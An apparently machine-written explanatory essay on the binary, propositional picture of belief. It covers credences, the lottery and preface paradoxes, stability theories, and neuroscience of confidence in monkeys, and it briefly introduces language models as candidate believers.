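# The binary, propositional picture of belief: how well it fits the human mind, and what that means for language models

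## What is the standard philosophical picture of belief?

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has towards whatever she takes to be true. The word in this sense implies neither faith nor doubt, though "I believe so" can convey either in everyday English. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that the mug is on the desk. Philosophers of mind ask how a physical creature can have such states at all, and epistemologists ask when a belief has good enough grounds to count as knowledge. People have recently begun to ask the same questions about chatbots, and the answers depend a good deal on what one thinks a belief is.

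The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge. It explains her action the way anybody would, by saying that she wanted a beer and thought there was some in the fridge.

Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge. Philosophers call what she believes a proposition, meaning what a declarative sentence expresses. A proposition is true or false, and it belongs to no particular language. A German who says "Im Kühlschrank ist Bier" about the same fridge expresses the same proposition as Sydney would in English. A propositional attitude is a mental state of taking a stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting one as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude, and P is a sentence expressing the proposition. Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge,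 her flatmate hopes that there is, and her doctor may fear it. These are different attitudes to the same proposition. Belief also differs from hope and desire in what has gone wrong when the world doesn't match it, which philosophers call a difference in "direction of fit". If the fridge turns out to be empty, Sydney has made a mistake, but the flatmate who only hoped for beer has not.

Sydney presumably had her belief before she got thirsty, and she would have it asleep. That makes it a standing belief, one she has even when she is not thinking about it. When the beer comes to mind and she starts to reason or plan with it, the belief is occurrent, which means active in thought. (Many authors write "dispositional" where this account has "standing". The label is unfortunate, because one can accept that people have standing beliefs without accepting dispositionalism, a theory that comes up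 below.)

To these definitions the standard picture adds three claims.

1. Belief is all-or-nothing. Once Sydney has considered whether there is beer in the fridge, she believes it, or disbelieves it (she believes there is none), or suspends judgment.
2. The content of a belief is a proposition. What Sydney believes is something definite, which other people can believe too and which is either true or false.
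3. One standing state explains assertion, inference and action together. The state that takes Sydney to the fridge is the same state that leads her to say "yes" when a guest asks about beer, and to conclude that she needn't go to the shop.

The claim about propositions has the widest support. According to the Stanford entry, most contemporary philosophers describe belief as a propositional attitude. AI researchers have adopted this definition too. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats it as the most common philosophical account before discussing the beliefs of AI systems.

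The three claims are easy to confuse, but someone can accept one and reject another, so evidence against one may not count against the others. Someone could hold that Sydney has only a degree of confidence that there is beer in the fridge (a credence, modelled as a number from 0 to 1). This view keeps the claim that beliefs are about propositions but rejects the claim that they are yes-or-no. Someone else could accept both of those claims and still doubt that whatever makes Sydney say "there's beer" also makes her walk to the fridge.

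### Why philosophers adopted it

Part of the reason is grammar. If Galileo believes that the earth moves, it follows that there is something Galileo believes. If Sara believes that the earth moves as well, there is something they both believe. Write B for the believing relation, g for Galileo, s for Sara and p for the proposition that the earth moves, and the inferences look like this:

- B(g, p); therefore ∃x B(g, x)
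- B(g, p) and B(s, p); therefore ∃x (B(g, x) and B(s, x))

The symbol ∃x means "there is some x such that". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that the inferences seem valid only if belief is a relation between a person and an object that two people can share and that can be true. Propositions meet both conditions. Gottlob Frege and, for a time, Bertrand Russell took this relation literally. Frege placed propositions in a "third realm" that was neither physical nor mental, but he never gave a detailed account of how a mind grasps an object outside space and time. By 1918 Russell had decided that "obviously propositions are nothing".

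The grammar of belief reports is weak evidence about psychology. We say that people do things for one another's sakes, but we don't conclude that sakes are objects. At most, we can learn from grammar how people report beliefs, but not what a person has to be like inside for those reports to be true.

A second motive comes from the theory of knowledge. On the traditional analysis, to know that there is beer in the fridge is to believe it, with justification, when it is true. Edmund Gettier criticised this analysis in 1963, but most of the repairs proposed since then keep belief as an ingredient. If knowing is a yes-or-no matter with a proposition as its object, it is natural to treat belief the same way. A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief, but the link between the two is still used in arguments about AI. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) calls it the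 easiest way to argue that language models have beliefs. On this argument, a model that correctly names the capital of France seems to know what the capital is, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper adds that a system can carry information without believing anything, so the main dispute is whether language models do more than carry information.

Logic studies what follows from what, and the things that follow from one another are propositions (or the sentences that express them). From "if it rains, it will pour" and "it will rain", one may conclude "it will pour". People who believe both premises typically come to believe the conclusion, so a causal sequence in a person's head parallels a logical relation between the contents of her beliefs. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to build the modern version of the picture, thought he could explain this parallel. A computer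 manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and a programmer can arrange the rules so that true premises lead to true conclusions. Fodor's idea was that brains may work the same way. Ordinary logic also encourages the yes-or-no view of belief, since one either has a premise to reason from or lacks it. Reasoning from something one is 80 per cent sure of requires probability theory.

The motive that bears most directly on minds is the explanation of action. Fodor thought that people predict one another's actions using rough laws. In his example, if someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring Q about, then, other things being equal, she will try to bring Q about. If P is Sydney drinking a beer and Q is her going to the fridge, the law predicts that she will try to go there. It has exceptions (she may have a seizure, or remember that she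 has given up drinking), but so do the laws of every science outside basic physics. Fodor argued that such predictions succeed too often for the beliefs and desires they refer to to be fictions.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether Sydney's reasons also cause her walk. In the first half of the twentieth century many of them, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, thought that citing a reason makes sense of an action without giving its cause. Donald Davidson turned opinion around, and the causal reading became dominant. That reading also makes the single-state claim attractive, because one belief can explain many different actions when combined with different desires. Sydney's belief about the fridge sends her to the kitchen if she wants beer, leads her to tell her guest about the beer if she wants to be a good host, and may keep her out of the kitchen altogether if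 she is trying to stay sober. The simplicity of this explanation counts in its favour, but it doesn't guarantee that a single state is the cause each time.

### What a belief does

Sydney can also imagine that there is beer in the fridge, or suppose it for the sake of argument. The proposition is the same in each case, so something else must make her state a belief. The usual answer is its functional role, which consists of what typically causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Functionalism is the view that such roles make mental states what they are. Similarly, a hard drive could be made of plastic or steel, and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it did the right job for a computer.

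A belief's role consists roughly of its typical causes and effects. Looking into the fridge in good light typically causes Sydney to believe that there is beer in it. If she believes that her flatmate went shopping and that he always buys beer when he does, she will typically infer that there is beer in the house. Her belief that a trip to the fridge would get her a beer, together with a desire for one and no stronger conflicting desire, typically causes her to intend to go. If someone asks whether there is beer, and she has no reason to hide the truth, she will say that there is.

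Each item on this list describes only what typically happens. Philosophers often accept functionalism about belief without giving any such list. The Stanford entry singles out Brian Loar as an exception, who put more weight on perception and action than on inference and assertion. The choice of weights makes little difference when the parts of the role occur together, as they do in Sydney's case, but it matters a great deal when a person says one thing and does another.

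The shorthand for this picture is the "belief box". To believe P is to have a representation of P in one's belief box, and to want P is to have one in the desire box. The box is a metaphor for the difference in use between a representation that someone relies on as true and one that she merely entertains. But it also makes the whole standard picture feel obvious. An item is either in the box or out of it, each item has its own content, and whatever the person says, infers or does draws on the same box. Someone used to the metaphor may find it hard to notice that these are three separate claims and that the metaphor is no evidence for any of them.

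### What has to be in the head

Representationalists take the box most seriously. They hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right functional role. Schwitzgebel, who opposes the view, says in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant one. Fodor gave it its best-known formulation: an organism has an attitude towards P if and only if it stands in a certain computational relation to a mental representation that means P. Believing is one such relation and desiring is another. So if Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge, something physical in her brain has that meaning and helps cause her to walk there. Fodor also held that the representation is a sentence in an internal code, the language of thought, but Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan are representationalists who do without this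 claim. An obvious problem for the theory is that Sydney believes that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and so on, and she can hardly have a separate representation for each. The common reply is that she explicitly represents that there are eight, and believes the rest implicitly because she could derive them immediately.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and think as if it were true. The classic source is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and the best-known current defender is Eric Schwitzgebel. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Schwitzgebel describes someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge. She is disposed to say so, to look there when she wants a beer, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The list is endless,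 and no single disposition on it is necessary or sufficient. A stingy man won't offer a guest any beer, but he still believes he has it. Earlier dispositionalists hoped to define belief by outward behaviour alone, and they failed because behaviour depends on everything else a person thinks and wants. Someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet. Schwitzgebel gives up that aim and includes feelings and other mental states in his account. He compares believing to having a personality trait such as a hot temper. A person can fit the profile of dispositions more or less well, and when she fits it only partly, there may be no correct yes-or-no answer about whether she believes.

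For interpretationists, a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour. Davidson imagined meeting a being whose language is wholly unfamiliar and trying to work out from its conduct what its utterances mean. A believer is a being for whom this could in principle be done. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, emphasises prediction. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and he counts anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity as a true believer. A lectern does not qualify. We could "predict" that it will stay put because it wants to be where it is, but we already knew that it would stay put. Dennett insists that the patterns in behaviour visible from the intentional stance are objective. Martians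 who could calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, work from a similar, recent formula by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, predicts its actions well enough.

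All these theorists assume that people have beliefs. Eliminativists deny this because they think the everyday theory behind the word is false. The theorists who accept beliefs disagree about whether having one depends on what is inside the head. The Stanford entry gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, behaving in every way like a normal human. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can say straight away that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist ought to wait until somebody has looked inside him. Representationalists can also attribute beliefs that others deny. Eric Mandelbaum, a representationalist, holds that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" comes to believe it even as she rejects it, because her mind stores the representation and it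 begins to influence her thinking. Schwitzgebel denies that a stored representation with so little effect on what she says and does is a belief.

Each side thinks the other has its priorities wrong. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) want a theory of belief built on generalisations about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs, and they think such a theory needs structured representations. Schwitzgebel objects in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that this commits them to an oversimplified picture of how the mind works. He accepts that some representation of P might be present whenever anyone believes P, but he refuses to make it part of the definition of belief. Dennett is harder to place than his reputation suggests. He argued that a system can be predictable across a wide range of situations only if it has a rich inner organisation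 that tracks its surroundings, so even his test severely limits what could be inside a believer, though it doesn't require one inner item per belief.

Hardly anyone holds all three claims in their strongest form. Dennett described a blunt version that he said no serious theorist holds: either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, the difference comes down to a physical state of your brain, and a good enough physiologist could in principle detect it even if you refused to talk, much as a doctor can find out whether you have a virus. Fodor comes close, but representationalists generally make room for implicit beliefs, and Mandelbaum has argued with Joseph Bendaña that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, possibly with several copies of the same one. Schwitzgebel gives up the all-or-nothing claim. Dennett warned that language forces us to state convictions more precisely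 than we hold them, and that we then mistake beliefs for sentences in the head. Robert Stalnaker, who identifies propositions with sets of possible worlds (ways things might be), allows that a small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor" may only half believe it. Philosophers use the standard picture by default, and when a case causes trouble for it, they usually drop one part and keep the rest.

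The other possible believer considered here is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its weights are numbers that an algorithm adjusted step by step during training to improve the model's predictions, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the temporary values it computes for a given input. An instance is one run of the model with a particular text in its context, so one set of weights can serve many instances at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to something tied to the thread of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

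## Is belief all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge and that she has a head, but she is presumably much surer about the head. If belief is all-or-nothing, something other than belief must explain this difference in confidence. Philosophers call all-or-nothing belief "full belief" and degrees of confidence "credences". A credence of 1 in a proposition means certainty that it is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means that the person thinks it is as likely to be true as false.

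### Credence and betting

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found the modern theory around 1930, used betting prices to get a number like 0.8, since nobody finds one by looking inward. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if there is beer in the fridge and nothing if there isn't. If Sydney thinks 80p is the fair price, meaning she would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket at that price, her credence is 0.8. By her estimate, a buyer would have a 0.8 chance of gaining 20p and a 0.2 chance of losing 80p, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 16p.

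Her prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose she would pay 80p for the beer ticket and 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is no beer. She would then pay £1.20 for two tickets that together are certain to pay £1. To avoid this certain loss, her credences in a proposition and in its negation must add up to 1, which is one of the rules of probability.

Betting prices measure confidence only crudely, since Sydney may dislike gambling, and an extra pound may matter less to her the more she has. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher working on the same problem in 1926, showed that if someone's preferences are orderly enough, they determine both how much she values each outcome and how confident she is of each proposition. Roger Clarke points out in his half of an exchange of essays, Clarke and Staffel (2022), *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, that neither man thought he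 was measuring a feeling. Ramsey's reason was that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". Julia Staffel responds to the worry that people don't have numbers in their heads. She borrows Michael Titelbaum's comparison with the temperature of a gas, which we measure in numbers even though the molecules have no numbers attached to them.

### The lottery and the preface

The obvious way to connect belief and credence is to say that believing something is just being confident enough of it. Richard Foley developed this proposal in the 1990s and traced it to some remarks of John Locke's. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson distinguishes two versions. The threshold view is a claim about what belief is, namely that to believe P is to have a credence in P above some threshold. The Lockean thesis, as Jackson uses the name, is a claim about rationality, that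 one ought to believe P if and only if one has a rational high credence in P. Someone could accept the Lockean thesis and still think that irrational people believe things they are not confident of.

Philosophers usually assume that the threshold is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, but they don't agree on where. Suppose it is 0.99, and take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The chance that ticket 1 loses is 0.999, so by the Lockean thesis Sydney should believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If she should believe each of these propositions, it seems that she should also believe their conjunction, which is that every ticket will lose. But she knows that one of them will win. Raising the threshold to any value below 1 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a lottery with enough tickets.

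Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, lays out the assumptions that produce this contradiction. Leaving aside the facts about the lottery itself, they come to three:

- Sufficiency: it is rational to believe P if it is rational to have a high enough credence in P.
- Conjunction closure: if it is rational to believe P and rational to believe Q, it is rational to believe "P and Q".
- Consistency: it is never rational to believe both P and its negation.

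The preface paradox causes trouble for the converse of sufficiency, the claim that it is rational to believe P only if a high credence in P is rational. Call this necessity. An author has written a book containing 100 claims. She has checked each with care and has a credence of 0.99 in each, and the claims are independent, which means that an error in one makes errors in the others no more or less likely. She believes every one of them, so by closure she should believe that all 100 are true. But her credence that all of them are true should be 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

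0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Necessity therefore implies that she should not believe it. She thinks her book probably contains a mistake, as authors often admit in their prefaces. With 100 claims, her credence in a mistake is about 0.63, which is too low for belief. But with 459 claims or more, it exceeds 0.99, and sufficiency and closure together imply that she should believe both that the book contains a mistake and that it doesn't.

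A popular response is to give up closure, as Henry Kyburg and Foley did. This is somewhat plausible, since a small risk of error in each claim adds up to a large risk for the whole book. But people normally argue by putting premises together, and without closure someone could accept every premise of a valid argument and reasonably refuse to accept the conclusion. Giving up closure also leaves Sydney with beliefs about the lottery that can't all be true, even if no belief is the negation of another. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson think a rational person can have inconsistent beliefs, so long as her credences are in order.

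Others keep closure and drop half of the Lockean thesis. If high credence isn't sufficient for belief, Sydney can be 0.999 confident that her ticket will lose without believing it, which resolves the lottery case but not the book case. If high credence isn't necessary, the book's author may believe that all 100 of her claims are true while giving this a credence of 0.37. That resolves the book case but not the lottery case, and it means believing something while thinking it probably false. Another option is to put the threshold at 1. Combining certainties yields a certainty, so closure and consistency both survive, but then either Sydney believes very little or credence 1 doesn't mean what it appeared to mean.

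### A threshold that depends on the case

Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep closure, consistency and credences below 1. His proposal, the subject of Leitgeb (2014), *The Stability Theory of Belief*, is that a belief needs a credence that is high and would stay high as new information came in. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives the condition precisely. Treat a proposition X as the set of possibilities in which it is true, and choose a threshold t of at least 0.5. Then X is stable if and only if

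Pr(X | E) > t for every E that is compatible with X and has Pr(E) > 0.

Pr(X | E) is the probability of X given E, so the condition means that only evidence that rules X out altogether could bring its probability down to the threshold or below. Leitgeb's original rule says that a person should believe the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it.

Suppose Sydney has lost her bottle opener. Her credences are 0.50 that it is in the drawer, 0.35 that it is in the dishwasher, 0.10 that it is in her coat and 0.05 that it is gone for good. Let t be 0.5. "It is in the drawer" is not stable, because its probability does not exceed t. "It is in the drawer or the dishwasher" starts at 0.85. The strongest evidence against it that doesn't rule it out is that the opener isn't in the drawer, which lowers its probability to 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. So she should believe that the opener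 is in one of those two places, without believing that it is in the drawer.

In the lottery, by contrast, "ticket 7 will lose" has a probability of 0.999 but is not stable. If Sydney learned that the winner was either ticket 7 or ticket 8, the probability would drop to 0.5. The strongest stable proposition is that some ticket will win, so she doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the contradiction does not arise.

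This is ingenious, but I suspect few people would recognise their own beliefs in it. If we divide the dishwasher into seven compartments and give each a credence of 0.05, Sydney is exactly as confident as before that the opener is in the drawer or the dishwasher. But that proposition is no longer stable, because she could learn that the opener is either in the top-left compartment or in her coat, and the proposition's probability would then be only a third. So what she should believe depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way, and his later version of the theory also lets a person choose a weaker stable proposition as the basis of her beliefs.

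Mierzewski shows that the original rule also violates a familiar form of reasoning by cases. Suppose Sydney's flatmate is equally likely to come home by bus or by bike, and has a 60 per cent chance of being late either way. If she learned that he took the bus, "he will be late" would be stable at t = 0.5, and she should believe it. The same is true if she learned that he took the bike. But before she learns either, it isn't stable, because finding out that he isn't both late and on the bike would lower its probability to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. So under the rule she shouldn't yet believe that he will be late, even though she should believe it once she learns how he travelled, whichever way that is.

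### High confidence without belief, and belief without high confidence

Besides the paradoxes, another reason to doubt that belief is high credence is that it can seem fine to believe one claim but odd to believe a more probable one. Suppose Sydney's flatmate tells her that he has put beer in the fridge. He is honest but a bit forgetful, so her credence should perhaps be 0.95. Most people would say that she may simply believe him. Her credence that her lottery ticket has lost is higher, at 0.999, yet it would be odd for her to simply believe this before she hears the result. If she took the matter as settled, she would have no reason to keep the ticket.

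Lara Buchak describes a case with more at stake than a lottery ticket. Your iPhone is stolen from a seminar room while you are out. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and you know little about either of them. Suppose you also know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal iPhones. Your credence that Jake did it should then be 10/11, or about 0.91. But Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he did it or blame him, because you have no evidence about Jake in particular. A Lockean who sets the threshold for belief at 0.99 could agree about this case, since 0.91 is too low. But a more lopsided statistic could raise your credence above any threshold below 1, and the evidence would still not be about Jake in particular.

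Martin Smith suggests that testimony can justify belief where a statistic can't because, if the flatmate turns out to be wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or a slip of memory. A winning ticket needs no special explanation, since some ticket had to win. Some Lockeans reply that we can rationally believe things on statistical grounds alone, while others deny that bare statistics justify high confidence about an individual. I find the first reply easier to accept about lottery tickets than about Jake.

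If Buchak is right, high credence is not enough for belief. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is Weak*, argue that it isn't needed either. On their view, believing something requires only thinking it likely, while asserting it requires much more. Part of their evidence is linguistic. "I think it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds natural. And "I don't think it's raining" usually conveys that the speaker thinks it isn't, whereas "I'm not certain that it's raining" doesn't convey that she is certain it isn't. In these respects "think" and "believe" resemble words for likelihood more than words for certainty.

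They even allow that a person may sometimes believe something with a credence below 0.5. Imagine a race in which horse five has a 40 per cent chance of winning and six other horses have 10 per cent each. A bettor can sensibly say "I think five will win." A simple threshold of 0.4 can't explain this, because her credence that five will lose is 0.6, so she would have to believe that too. She seems to be picking the best answer to the question of which horse will win, which is different from being confident that five will win.

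Clarke replies in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that other everyday English expressions for attributing belief don't behave like "think" and "believe" in these tests. He argues that even if those two verbs are weak, there is a stronger notion of belief that is just as ordinary. This seems right to me, and it makes the dispute over the verbs less important. We can't learn from how English speakers use "I think" whether people also treat some questions as closed, which is what matters to the standard picture.

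### Which comes first?

Anyone who accepts both belief and credence has to explain how they are related. Some philosophers take credence as basic, and a few of them, such as Richard Jeffrey, would rather do without belief. Their best argument is that credence is enough to guide action. Suppose Sydney is walking past a shop and is 80 per cent confident that there is beer at home. Whether she should stop depends on how confident she is, how much trouble it would be to stop, and how bad it would be to have nothing for her guests. If her belief that there is beer supports the same choice as her credence, it is superfluous, and if it supports a different one, she would do better to follow her credence. Mark Kaplan calls this the Bayesian challenge.

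Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder answer that beliefs have features that credences lack. If the fridge is empty, someone who believed there was beer in it was wrong, but someone with a credence of 0.8 wasn't exactly wrong, since she had allowed for an empty fridge. This isn't a problem for those who identify belief with credence 1, since anyone who is certain of a falsehood is mistaken. But their view has the familiar problem that a person should then stake her house on any of her beliefs to win a penny, and hardly anyone would do that for all of them.

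Others take belief as basic. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, defend the view that credences are themselves beliefs, and that their degree comes from what the person believes. On the simplest version, having a credence of 0.8 that there is beer is just believing that the probability of beer is 0.8. The view is attractive because it needs only one kind of attitude, with the numbers going into the content. The usual objection is that toddlers and dogs can be more or less confident without having any concept of probability. Moon and Jackson reply that these creatures either have some concept of probability or don't have credences.

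Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, raises an objection I find harder to answer. Someone might happily bet on a proposition and say she is confident of it, while admitting that her evidence doesn't make it probable. She may be irrational, but we can understand her. If having a high credence were just believing that one's evidence makes the proposition probable, we couldn't understand her, because she would both have and lack the same belief. We can repair the definition by reading "probability" as something other than support by the evidence. But Schwarz suspects that we can't explain what it is to have the belief about probability without already using the notion of credence, so the definition wouldn't reduce credence to belief.

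Dualists accept both belief and credence and reduce neither to the other. They can easily explain how Sydney can be surer of losing the lottery than of having beer, yet believe only that there is beer. But to answer the Bayesian challenge, they have to say what belief adds to credence. Dualism also leaves open whether belief and high credence always go together in practice or whether, as Jackson's "strong dualism" holds, someone can believe something and have a low credence in it.

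Schwarz thinks the dispute is confused. We desire some things more than others, and nobody asks how these graded desires relate to a second set of ungraded ones. "Desire" is an ungraded word for something that comes in degrees, and he sees no reason to assume that "belief" is different. Whether he is right depends on whether some function can be served only by an ungraded state.

### What full belief might be for

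Staffel thinks that people represent some things as true and others as more or less likely, and that nobody can treat the same thing both ways at once in the same piece of reasoning. For example, if Sydney treats it as true that there is beer in the fridge, she plans her evening without considering that the fridge might be empty. If she treats it as likely, she has to take that possibility into account.

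The second way requires considering too many possibilities. Suppose that Sydney's plans for a party depend on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is beer, whether the oven works and whether the neighbours are away. There are 2²⁰ combinations of answers, which is just over a million. If she takes 17 of the questions as settled, she has only eight combinations to think about. A being with unlimited time and memory wouldn't need this shortcut, but Sydney has to finish planning before her guests arrive at seven. The need for such shortcuts is the best answer to the Bayesian challenge, because it explains why someone might need full beliefs even if her credences would guide her better if she could use them all. Whether human minds work this way is a question for psychology.

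Ross and Schroeder similarly hold that believing something means being disposed to treat it as true in one's reasoning by default, and a default can be overridden. Sydney believes that the bottles on the top shelf are alcohol-free, and she would drink one herself without checking the label. When a guest tells her that his medication makes alcohol dangerous, she reads the label. If the threshold for belief rises with the stakes, she stopped believing the bottles were alcohol-free as soon as he mentioned his medication, although she had learned nothing new about them. It seems more natural to say that she still believed it but decided not to rely on it.

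Staffel models such beliefs by giving them credence 1 within a particular piece of reasoning. This brings her close to Clarke, who thinks that full belief is a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse. But on the standard Bayesian rule for learning, a credence of 1 can never fall, because if Pr(P) = 1, then Pr(P | E) = 1 for any evidence E with a probability above zero. Once Sydney had closed a question, she could never reopen it, even for a guest on medication. Staffel accepts that the rule has to change. The new rule would have to specify when Sydney should stop taking the beer for granted, without making her keep track of the small doubts she had set aside to save effort.

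## Does the mind settle on yes or no, or keep track of probabilities?

Psychologists and neuroscientists can test Staffel's suggestion that people close some questions to save effort and keep others open. Some have looked for degrees of confidence in the activity of brain cells. Others have asked people how sure they are of something and then checked whether they reason as if they were that sure. A third group has studied whether people can understand a claim without believing it at the moment they hear it. Their results seem to conflict, but they concern very different beliefs, from a monkey's split-second judgment about moving dots to a reader's opinion of a robber.

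### How neurons could carry a probability

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron in the auditory system might produce more spikes for noises on the left than for noises on the right, but the same noise may produce five spikes on one occasion and eight on the next. In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget worked out how a group of unreliable neurons could still represent how likely each possibility is.

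Suppose a bottle rolls off the counter behind Sydney, and she has to judge by ear whether it fell to her left or her right. Take just two neurons. In a tenth of a second, one of them produces six spikes on average for a noise on the left and four for a noise on the right, and the other does the opposite. Suppose also that the spikes come at random and independently, like raindrops on a windowpane. (Their number then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution.) If left and right were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of left are

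odds = (6/4)^(L − R)

where L is the number of spikes from the first neuron and R the number from the second. Six spikes against four gives odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.69. Twelve against eight gives 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.84. The proportion of spikes from each neuron is the same in both cases, but the larger total means greater certainty.

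A louder crash might double all the averages. The formula would still hold, because 12/8 is the same ratio as 6/4, so the part of the brain that reads the spikes could use it without information about the crash's loudness. If Sydney also glimpsed something move, and her visual neurons have the same ratio, adding their spikes to the auditory ones multiplies the odds from sound by the odds from sight, as probability theory requires for independent pieces of evidence. A real population has many neurons, each most active for a different direction, and the same kind of calculation gives a probability for every direction.

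In this theory, the randomness of spikes is an essential part of how the brain encodes probabilities, as Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) point out in *The redemption of noise*. The formula above works only because the spikes are random in a known way.

A scientist who knows the averages can calculate odds from spikes even if nothing else in the brain uses the spikes that way, so this doesn't show that the brain itself works with odds. Pouget, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic brains*, consider the evidence strong that the brain both represents probability distributions and reasons with them. Some of the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which an animal can act on its doubts.

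### Monkeys that play safe

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (2009), Kiani and Shadlen showed two rhesus monkeys a cloud of dots. Some of the dots moved in one direction while the rest moved at random, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. A right answer earned a drink, and a wrong one brought no drink and a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Choosing it earned a smaller drink, about 80 per cent of the full amount, regardless of which way the dots had moved. The monkey couldn't tell in advance whether this safe option would appear, so it had to decide on a direction every time.

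To get the most to drink, a monkey should take the safe option whenever its chance of being right is below about 0.8. The monkeys did take it more often when fewer dots moved together or the display was shorter, though they might only have learned to avoid hard displays. But when they turned the safe option down, they were right more often than on trials of the same difficulty where they didn't have it. The same thing happened when Kiani and Shadlen replayed identical dots, so the monkeys must have been responding to something inside them that varied between viewings.

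Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region that is active when a monkey plans to move its eyes. For each neuron, they placed one of the two direction targets in the part of the visual field it responds to. The neuron fired faster before the monkey chose that target and slower before it chose the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later chose the safe option, the firing settled at an intermediate level before that option had appeared.

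Firing rates on these trials varied significantly less than they would have if the monkey had been fully decided every time, with high firing on some trials and low firing on others. This counts against an all-or-nothing explanation of the intermediate average. Kiani and Shadlen also checked whether hard displays might separately cause both intermediate firing and caution. They compared each trial with the average for displays of the same strength and direction, and the remaining variation in firing still predicted whether the monkey would play safe. The effect of any one neuron was small, but each is only one of a large population.

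The researchers explain the results with a running total of evidence. The total starts at neutral, moves one way with evidence for leftward motion and the other way with evidence for rightward, and stops when it reaches a limit or the evidence runs out. The monkey's answer depends on which side of neutral the total ends up on. The odds that the answer is right depend on how far from neutral the total is and how long it took to get there, since a slow decision usually means weak evidence. A single process supplies both a yes-or-no choice and a degree of confidence. In a University of Washington press release, the researchers said that even a binary choice leaves behind "a quantity that represents a degree of belief". *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network that also came to use one variable for both choice and confidence when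 trained on a similar task.

A later study, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, partly supports this account. Its two monkeys chose the safe option in the same pattern. When the researchers used light to suppress neurons in a visual area that responds to motion, they temporarily biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, at least for the neurons that supply the sensory information.

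Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed recordings of between 54 and 203 neurons at a time from two monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready. Just before a monkey looked at a target, the average firing of the neurons that favoured it reached about the same level whether the dots' motion had been easy or hard to judge, so that average could carry hardly any information about confidence. But some of the neurons fired more after strong motion and others fired more after a slow decision, and these differences cancelled out in the average. A simple statistical decoder that had each neuron's spikes separately could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked them correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, these monkeys had no safe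 option or other way to report their confidence, so it is unclear whether they used the information that the decoder found.

The monkey's judgment is very different from Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge, and even more different from a general belief, such as that sugar is bad for teeth. The monkey is judging something right in front of it, and has at most a few seconds to choose between two answers, each of which goes with an eye movement. The neurons might even represent how strongly the monkey is inclined to look left, rather than how likely it is that the dots moved left. Shadlen and Kiani (2013) define a decision as "a commitment to a proposition or plan of action", which covers both readings, and they suggest that the mechanisms behind these decisions reveal principles of cognition in general.

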